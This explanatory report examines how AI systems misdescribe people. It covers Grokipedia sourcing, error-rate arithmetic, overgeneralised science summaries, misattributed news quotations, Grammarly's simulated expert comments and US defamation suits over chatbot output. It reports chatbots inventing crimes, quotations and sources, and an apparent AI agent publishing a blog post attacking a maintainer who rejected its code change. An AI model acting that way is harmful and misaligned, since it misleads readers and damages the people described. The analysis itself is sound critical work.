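Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost all of Grokipedia's entries within three days and compared them with the matching Wikipedia articles. A notice on 56% of the entries identified them as adapted from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the original. The rest were less similar, and the typical one was 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart, measured by the number of sections and headings.

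The longer entries cited more sources, including more bad ones. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they consider unreliable and have blacklisted the worst. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's entries, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Among entries without the Wikipedia notice, the figures were 11.7% and 0.9%. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the Wikipedia articles cited neither. These are very few citations for an encyclopedia of that size. The list also favours Wikipedia because its own editors wrote it, but the researchers got a similar result with reliability scores from outside experts. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, though he did this study independently.

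In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grokipedia's rewriting of Wikipedia concentrated on Wikipedia's best articles and leaned towards biographies, politics, society and history. Entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament were less similar to their Wikipedia versions than other entries were. A later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia equivalents. According to Trinity College Dublin, where some of the researchers work, many pairs were similar, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

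Neither study measured how many of Grokipedia's statements about people are false. A departure from Wikipedia may be an improvement. Triedman and Mantzarlis found Grokipedia's summary of the Canadian actress Ellen David's career more readable than Wikipedia's, which is one very long sentence. A weak source can also be right about a birthday. But a biography that relies on weak sources is harder for a reader to check, and comparing style and citations would not have revealed the error about Adair.

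### From claims to whole biographies

An error rate of 1% per claim sounds low, but a biography contains many claims. Suppose it has n claims and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is p multiplied by itself n times, so

> chance of at least one error = 1 − pⁿ

If a description makes thirty claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. At 96% accuracy, it is about 71%. OpenAI measured accuracy close to these two levels for gpt-5-thinking with and without browsing, respectively. For o3 without browsing, at 75.8% accuracy, the chance of getting all thirty claims right would be about 1 in 4,000.

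The formula is an approximation, because errors in a biography are not independent. If a system retrieves the article about the technician instead of the hydrologist, it may get Velting's nationality, employer and court record all wrong. When one claim in a hundred is wrong, a thirty-claim biography contains 0.3 errors on average. The share of biographies with at least one error could then be anywhere from 1%, if every claim in the faulty ones were wrong, to 30%, if each faulty one contained exactly one error. The formula's 26% is near the top of that range.

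Error rates also differ between people, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model makes no errors about the famous half of its subjects and gets 2% of claims wrong about the obscure half. Its overall error rate is 1%, but a thirty-claim biography of someone in the obscure half has a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

OpenAI's results for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are mostly not about people, show how far error rates per claim and per answer can differ. With browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, and the average answer contained between seven and eight claims. If the errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. Some of the gap arises because the rate per answer excludes minor errors, which the rate per claim includes, and some probably arises because errors cluster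 in the same answers. For o3, OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of claims and a major error in 22% of answers.

### Serious errors

The distinction between major and minor errors is especially important in a biography. A thirty-claim profile of Velting whose only error is the false conviction would have a factual precision of 97%. A profile of the same length that gets three dates wrong would have a precision of only 90%, but Velting would much prefer it.

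In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as a man who had confessed in court to child abuse. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, report that the crimes came from cases he had covered as a court reporter. Copilot also called him a con man who preyed on widows, and gave out his address and telephone number. The trials had taken place and Bernklau had been in the courtroom, but Copilot got his role wrong. A count of errors would not show how serious that mistake was for him.

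Magnussen and Böhme propose sorting errors about people into eight kinds: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. This would distinguish calling a reporter a defendant from dating a scientist's job change a year too early, but it would not by itself rank errors by harm. A wrong date is usually trivial, but it can matter if it places someone at a company during a fraud. Magnussen and Böhme also found no discussion of the accuracy of personal data in several widely cited surveys of privacy research on language models. Most of that research concerns models that reveal true information.

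Serious errors are probably much rarer than wrong dates, which makes them hard to find in a small test. If a model invented a crime in one in 10,000 biographies, a test of 183 biographies would have less than a 2% chance of including one. Even if the test found no false accusations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.6%. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, the difference between those rates could mean thousands more people falsely accused.

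The tests also leave out most people, because researchers need a source to check against and so choose subjects who have Wikipedia pages or published careers. Renze and Monperrus avoided this problem by checking texts about themselves, but that requires a willing subject and, in Renze's case, two memoirs. None of the tests described here measured Google's AI Overviews, which are perhaps the descriptions a stranger is most likely to see when searching for a private person's name.

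Most tests also check one answer per person, although a chatbot may answer differently the next time. If one in every hundred answers about Velting mentions the fine and a hundred people each ask about her once, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of them will read about it. If Velting asks once herself to check for errors, there is a 99% chance that the answer won't mention the fine.

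## How faithfully do AI systems report a person's work and views?

A birth certificate can confirm Nora Velting's date of birth, but no comparable document records what she thinks about dams. To check a claim about her views, someone has to find what she wrote, work out what she meant, and judge whether the summary means the same thing. Careful readers can disagree about that, and Velting may have changed her mind since writing it.

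### One sentence, four summaries

A view has a strength, a scope, conditions and a time at which the person held it. A summary can get any of these wrong while mentioning all the right topics. Suppose that Velting wrote this in a 2019 paper:

> The town should probably remove the Tessel Dam rather than repair it, provided that it first secures another source of water.

In 2023 she withdrew the recommendation, because a new survey had shown that the dam's foundations were sounder than she had thought. Each of these later summaries contains one error:

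| Summary | Error |
|---|---|
| In 2019, Velting wrote that the town must remove the Tessel Dam rather than repair it, provided that it first secures another source of water. | Strength: "should probably" has become "must". |
| In 2019, Velting wrote that towns should probably remove old dams rather than repair them, provided that they first secure another source of water. | Scope: one dam has become old dams in general. |
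| In 2019, Velting wrote that the town should probably remove the Tessel Dam rather than repair it. | Conditions: the new source of water is missing. |
| Velting thinks that the town should probably remove the Tessel Dam rather than repair it, provided that it first secures another source of water. | Time: she no longer thinks so. |

Leaving out the condition is probably the most dangerous of these errors, because it makes Velting appear willing to leave a town without water. The outdated summary is the hardest to catch because it matches the paper almost word for word, so a checker would have to know that she had published something later. All four errors appear in one sentence of her AI-written profile, which states that she believes governments should demolish all large dams, but a checker counting atomic claims would record only one mistake.

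These are distorted views, because each starts from something Velting wrote. An AI system can also produce a false quotation, which puts words she never used in quotation marks, or a simulated opinion, which attributes to her a guess at what she would say about something she has never discussed. Anyone with the source can check a quotation by searching for the words, but they have to read the paper to check for a distorted view. Nobody can check a simulated opinion against a source, because none exists.

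### Overgeneralised science

AI summaries of research often broaden its conclusions. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

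The researchers checked whether summaries turned a finding about a particular group into a claim about a whole category, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial's conclusion was that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the conclusion had not mentioned safety.

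Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad claim of this sort. The table shows how many summaries did, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

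Asking for accuracy made three of these four models less faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may backfire, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested the idea. Users who want a faithful summary would do better to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

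Most of the errors made the research sound more broadly applicable. After a simple request, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim to 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had none (60%), but removed one from only 3 of the 20 that did (15%). A scientist whose work reaches the public this way will sound too bold more often than too cautious. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, since the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones that apply to everybody.

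The paper recommends Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of the medical abstracts contained broad claims 40 times out of 100, twice as often as the abstracts themselves, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Human writers can exaggerate too. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. However, these experts had little reason to oversell the research, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

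The study also counts some changes that few scientists would mind, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with". It measured how far each summary departed from the text, not what the paper's authors thought of it. The dulaglutide trial's author might forgive a change of tense but not the word "safe". Developers have since replaced most of these models, but newer models are not necessarily more faithful. ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, all tested in March 2025, generally did worse than the older models in the study.

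### Quotations in the news

Chatbots also report what politicians and other public figures have said. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, including whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

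The most common problem in EBU (2025) was poor sourcing. In 31% of answers, attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect. Gemini raised this average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with its accuracy. Gemini's rate was 20% and Copilot's was 4%. Some quotations seem to have been invented, while others altered real statements. Sharon Graham, the head of a British trade union, had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed her words to "drastic pay reductions". This kept her meaning but attributed to her a phrase she hadn't used, and she had presumably chosen the word "savage" on purpose.

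ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. He had called it "a very stupid thing to do", and the broadcaster's evaluator thought the mistake probably came from news reports that had paraphrased him. ChatGPT also said President Zelensky had described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed that description to Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister.

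The journalists also judged whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact, and found a significant problem in 6%. Copilot, for example, presented praise of NATO as fact when it came from an interview with a Czech politician. Other answers attributed views to broadcasters that had not expressed them. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This last kind of error could easily affect private people, who have said almost nothing publicly on most subjects.

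These figures come from journalists whose employers compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to credit broadcasters for things they had not published. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems separating fact from opinion fell from 12% in an earlier round to 3% about six months later. This comparison is rough because the two rounds used different versions of some assistants.

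### The Shambaugh quotations

Professional journalists can repeat a false quotation from an AI system. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, according to Willison (2026), an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it, and the account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

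404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's explanation for the rejection, that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." This attributes a motive to him that an outsider could not easily prove or disprove. 404 Media could not establish whether the claim came from an agent acting alone or a human posing as one. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* says that some mixture of generated text and human involvement was likely. An apology later replaced the post.

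On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that quoted Shambaugh, who then pointed out that he had never said the words. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) announced a retraction and explained that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site had a written policy on AI, and its editors acknowledged that they had for years covered the risks of relying on such tools. The site later dismissed one of the article's authors, as Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) confirmed.

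An email to Shambaugh before publication would have prevented this. Correcting the article afterwards was fairly quick because he read it, knew what he had said, and already had an audience following the story. Velting would have none of these advantages if an official's unpublished briefing misquoted her.

The episode has since led to more AI-written text about the people involved. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), names the dismissed reporter and identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental one based on Claude Code. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

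### Grammarly's experts

In August 2025, Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched a feature called Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. It produced simulated comments on a customer's draft under the names of well-known people such as Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the feature also used the names of lesser-known academics and of people who had died, apparently without anyone's permission.

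Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, learned from another journalist's article that she was one of the experts. On 11 March 2026 she sued on behalf of herself and the others, who she believes number at least in the hundreds. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), customers saw a message that Grammarly was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", and then comments such as "Lead with personal stake" under her name beside the text. Customers who clicked on a comment got a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and could insert an example into their draft.

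Angwin had never seen the drafts. The complaint alleges that the company analysed her published work to infer what advice she would give, and that she might disagree entirely with the advice it produced. It also raises the possibility of a customer following a suggestion, getting a bad grade and blaming her.

Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, considers the lawsuit baseless. According to Particle News' *Grammarly CEO defends scrapped Expert Review as attribution not impersonation*, he apologised for how the company had introduced the feature but argued that it only credited its sources. His defence has some merit, since a writing tool that quoted a passage from Angwin's books and named her would be doing what any textbook does. But a credit normally leads readers to something the person wrote. This feature put her name on a new comment about a text she hadn't read, and check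 marks next to the experts' names could have suggested that they had approved the comments.

Mehrotra said the company removed Expert Review because it was unpopular. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026), a lawyer's account of the case, reports that the company disabled the feature on the day Angwin sued. A company of its size could have sent a few hundred letters asking for permission with modest effort. But even if she had given permission, Angwin could not have checked the new comments the feature produced for each customer's draft.

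### Harm without defamation

False quotations, distorted views and simulated opinions can all harm people without damaging their reputations, and so without being defamatory. Suppose a chatbot falsely quotes Velting as praising the "excellent work" of the engineers at the Tessel Dam. Nobody would think less of her for it, but if the dam later failed, reporters would ask her why she had said it.

A distorted view may do more harm to readers than to the person described. A town council would make a serious mistake if it demolished a dam because of a summary that left out the need for a new water supply. Readers can still blame the person, and broadcasters fear the same will happen to them. In research the BBC published alongside its study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

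A simulated opinion takes away a person's choice about whether to speak. It can also cost them money, since a journalist who might have charged for advice has to compete with a free imitation of herself. This can be true even if the advice is good and she would have agreed with all of it. Angwin's claims therefore concern the commercial use of her name, and she can make them without showing that any comment made her look foolish.

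The legal claims rest on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Schneider writes that more than 30 American states have statutes on it. New York's law requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name for advertising or trade, but it generally doesn't cover news, commentary or satire. Most courts apply the law of the state where the named person lives, so the same feature can be lawful for one expert but not another. Angwin wants a federal law instead. In a newspaper article quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she notes that some states protect only celebrities and others cover only advertising.

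Neither kind of law would help Velting much with the AI-written briefing that describes her as wanting every large dam demolished. The officials who commissioned it aren't using her name to sell anything. Many respectable people hold that view, so she might struggle to show the claim had damaged her reputation. The officials could still decide she was too extreme to consult about a dam she would have advised them to keep.

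## When is a company liable for AI defamation in the United States?

Nora Velting would have a better case over the false claim that a court fined her for falsifying samples than over the false opinion about dams. Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputations, and the claim about the fine would make people think less of her as a scientist. It is less clear that she could win against a company whose model composed the statement. In October 2025, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* cited a Wall Street Journal report that no American court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over a chatbot. A Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI that May after reviewing the evidence. In 2026, courts in Delaware and Illinois let lawsuits against Google continue, but neither has decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations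 are true.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Each state has its own defamation law. In general, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to somebody else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. Most of these are harder to prove when an AI wrote the statement.

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary of the OpenAI case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. A newspaper report of a fine easily meets this test. Companies argue that a chatbot's answer doesn't, because they warn users that it may be wrong.

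Falsity is usually the easiest element to prove. American courts tend to overlook small inaccuracies if the gist of a statement is true, so Velting could not expect to win a case over the wrong date for a fine she had really received. But her profile conflates her with another person who was fined, so the claim that she paid the fine is false.

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. When a newspaper prints an article, courts presume that somebody read it, and they might presume the same of a standing page on a website. But a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and the subject may never find out who saw it. OpenAI has also denied that ChatGPT's answers are publications. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes the company's argument that ChatGPT is "a private drafting tool" and that users own the output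 and are responsible for it. That description reasonably fits someone who writes a speech with ChatGPT's help, but not a manager who asks it who Nora Velting is.

States differ on whether a plaintiff must prove harm. Some presume harm from certain accusations, such as that a person committed a crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. Tennessee requires proof of harm but accepts humiliation or emotional distress, so a plaintiff there need not have lost money.

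### Fault and knowledge

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who they are. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show actual malice, which means that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Actual malice does not require ill will, but public figures must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. The Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) to leave room for public debate.

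Some people are public figures only on particular subjects. Velting would probably count as a private person in most disputes, but if she had led a public campaign to save the Tessel Dam, a company could argue that she was a public figure on that subject and therefore had to prove actual malice.

Courts designed both standards for human publishers, who can be questioned about what they knew or doubted. A model may assign the statement about Velting's fine a low probability and still generate it, but none of these courts has treated a probability as knowledge. If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). There is little case law on who those people are when software writes the text.

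Having employees read as little as possible may not protect a company from liability. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a fraud case about scam advertisements on Facebook, Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. A federal judge in California rejected this argument, calling it "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judge for dealing so briefly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. The ruling also concerned aiding fraud, which has different rules from defamation.

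### Walters v. OpenAI

Of the three lawsuits, only Mark Walters's has reached a decision on the evidence. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who used ChatGPT, was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it. He already had a copy of the complaint, and ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts he pasted in. When he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not open it. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters, described as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was false.

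OpenAI first filed a motion to dismiss, which a court grants when the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if the allegations were true. The Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia denied the motion in January 2024. Its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it offers little guidance for other cases. After discovery, in which the two sides gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. The court granted it on 19 May 2025 on three separate grounds.

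One of the court's reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and it had just responded that it could not read the document. An expert for OpenAI testified, according to ABA Journal, that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". The court also relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed it. But Riehl was an unusual reader, because he sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint. A manager who asks a chatbot about Velting has nothing to compare the answer with.

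The court also found no fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce false statements. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable for every error no matter how careful it has been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. The court also held that Walters, whose radio programme has a large audience, was at least a limited-purpose public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Because he had not shown negligence, he could not meet this higher standard.

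Finally, Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no harm, and he was not seeking compensation for any. That defeated the presumption that a false accusation of crime is harmful. Georgia law also barred him from recovering punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

Because Walters's case was so weak, the ruling is a poor guide to stronger ones. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, another post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman concludes that the ruling offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable. He also sees a problem with measuring care by industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set those standards and so will probably always meet them, while a smaller developer may not be able to afford to. For Velting,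 the most important part of the ruling is probably its rejection of strict liability. She would have to prove negligence, and for that she would need an expert to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken and didn't.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has sued two AI companies over similar claims. He sued one of them, Meta, in April 2025 and settled in August. Meta agreed to take him on as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, and PPC Land reports that the exact terms remain undisclosed. No court ruled on the case, so it sets no precedent.

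Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. According to his complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. On 13 December he asked for a retraction in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck alleges that the false statements continued, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

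The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that he dates between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after those letters. Most falsely attributed sexual misconduct or other crimes to him. Two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist, and four placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. He also alleges that Google's AI made up sources for its claims. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

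Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams rejected all three arguments. At this stage she had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Delaware's standard is also low. A claim needs only to be possible, so she could dismiss the case only if no reasonable reading of the complaint would entitle him to any remedy.

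Starbuck's most striking evidence of publication was an alleged answer from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods about him and then rely on this answer. Adams would not assume that the number was false, because the system might have tracked its users and reported the figure correctly. She accepted, however, that Starbuck might later find it hard to prove that other people had received the statements.

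Google's objection would be much stronger at a trial. A chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a count of other users' conversations, and a precise figure with no visible source looks like another hallucination. Google's own records may reveal the actual number during discovery. Starbuck also alleges that two people approached him about Google's statements. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe that Starbuck had taken part in the riot. If his lawyers can identify these two people and obtain their testimony, that testimony would be far better evidence than the chatbot's number, though it would show a much smaller audience.

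The parties agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He relies partly on another alleged admission in the AI's output, that Google deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Adams called this theory "sensational" but thought it premature to discount it (Claims Journal, 2026). The theory has the same weakness as the user count, because a model's output about why it was built is not a record of what its engineers intended.

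The letters to Google's legal department are a more conventional kind of evidence. The judge had not seen them, but she considered it possible that they identified the same 22 statements, and that the people responsible for Google's AI received them and could have acted but did not. The July and August letters are unlikely to describe an output that first appeared in October, such as the false claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. Unless Google's AI had made the same claim earlier, the letters are weak evidence that anyone knew it was false.

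The damages argument failed because Starbuck alleged emotional distress, including fear that someone would attack his family over crimes he had not committed. These allegations were enough even under Tennessee's stricter rules, which Google wanted the court to apply.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit arose from a much more ordinary use of AI. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who was later convicted. Keene's own conviction was expunged, and his memoir about these events became the television series *Black Bird*.

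According to the complaint, four AI Overviews made false statements about Keene between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three appeared after searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth". One described him as serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, another as serving it for the murders of three women, and the third as having been convicted of drug trafficking. The fourth appeared after a search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" and described him as serving a life sentence in prison in Butner, North Carolina. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that, Keene alleges, did not contain the false statement. Google may have confused him with Hall, whose name appears alongside his in accounts of the story.

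On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois let the claim proceed over the three overviews about a life sentence. Reason, which published long extracts from the ruling, notes that the three do not include the overview about drug trafficking. That overview was also much closer to the truth, since Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy.

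Google relied on *Walters*, but Judge Durkin found the two situations very different. Riehl had chosen to ask a chatbot for a piece of work and had seen repeated signs that the result was unreliable. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Durkin quoted Google's own description of its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information", and thought many ordinary users would have no reason to check the summary.

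This reasoning could help many more people than Starbuck's case could, because a search for a name requires no special prompt and Google decides whether to put an AI-written answer above the results. The ruling is also somewhat stronger than Delaware's because federal courts require a plaintiff's allegations to be plausible, while Delaware courts require only that the claim be possible. But Durkin still assumed that Keene's allegations were true.

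Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October that, according to Bot Mutiny, describes further errors in 2026. On 15 June, nearly a year after his last complaint to Google, an AI Overview allegedly repeated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner. Others allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin. The complaint puts his claim at no less than $2.5 million on its first page but at "$250.000.000", apparently meaning $250 million, in a later passage. Google had not answered the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day, and news coverage shows no later ruling as of early December 2026.

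### Disclaimers, links and leading prompts

Google and OpenAI both argue that their warnings stop readers from taking AI output as fact. Google made this argument in a January brief in Keene's case (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). OpenAI won with a version of it, but Riehl had seen several warnings, including a specific one that ChatGPT could not open his link. A line under every answer saying that AI may make mistakes gives readers much less to go on, because it appears with both Velting's correct job title and the false fine and doesn't show which to check.

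Walters compared OpenAI with a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. He argued in a brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that libel law "would be very different indeed" if disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. The comparison is persuasive for a product that people use to look up facts, but less so in the case of Riehl, who was warned about this particular answer and didn't believe it.

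There is also a case for giving warnings some legal weight. An AEI commentary on *Walters* argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot produces. If a reporter printed a chatbot's false claim without checking it, the person described would have a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the developer. That division of responsibility may be sensible, but it does not help someone whose prospective employer reads the chatbot's answer and never publishes it.

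A disclaimer can also bear on fault. Warning users shows some care, and the Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in its favour on negligence. But a warning is not evidence that a company was unaware of a particular falsehood after somebody had pointed it out. Neither 2026 ruling decided how much disclaimers matter. Google asked Adams to consider warnings that were not in Starbuck's complaint, but she declined because she could not tell what they said or which users saw them. In Keene's case, whether there were any warnings is in dispute, because his lawyer's test searches allegedly showed none.

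Google's second defence in Keene's case was that users could have clicked the link and found the truth on Wikipedia. Durkin answered that readers would discover the contradiction only after opening the page, and that a citation makes a statement look more reliable. The link would be a better defence if the overview had told readers that its sources disagreed. Without that warning, the link lets readers check the claim but also makes checking seem unnecessary. If a company's system invents its sources, as Starbuck alleges, the citations may help the plaintiff, because courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice.

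Companies also blame the user's prompts. When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said that a sufficiently creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. This is true, and it matters for publication as well as for fairness. If Starbuck got the chatbot to make the false statements himself and nobody else received them, Google did not publish them to a third party. Adams recognised that Starbuck might have been the only recipient of some outputs, but for now she had to infer that others had received them too. She also would not assume that he had manipulated the system into its alleged admissions.

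The defence is weak when the query is like "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Velting's best way to collect evidence would be to ask a short, neutral question, as a stranger would, and keep a dated copy of the question and answer. This would show what the system can produce, but she would still need a witness or the company's records to prove that someone else had received the claim about the fine.

### Section 230

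Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a powerful defence against claims over what their users write. A court cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts that a court fined Velting, she can sue the user but not Meta.

It is unsettled whether the law protects a company from claims over text that its own AI composes. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described the question as one of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to decide it. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments against Starbuck, and it assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory.

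Courts have considered whether Section 230 covers other uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a site does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate what users post. On 24 March 2026, a judge of the same court decided two cases about scam advertisements on Meta's services. He dismissed the claims in *Suddeth* under Section 230, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. He refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the false text and images.

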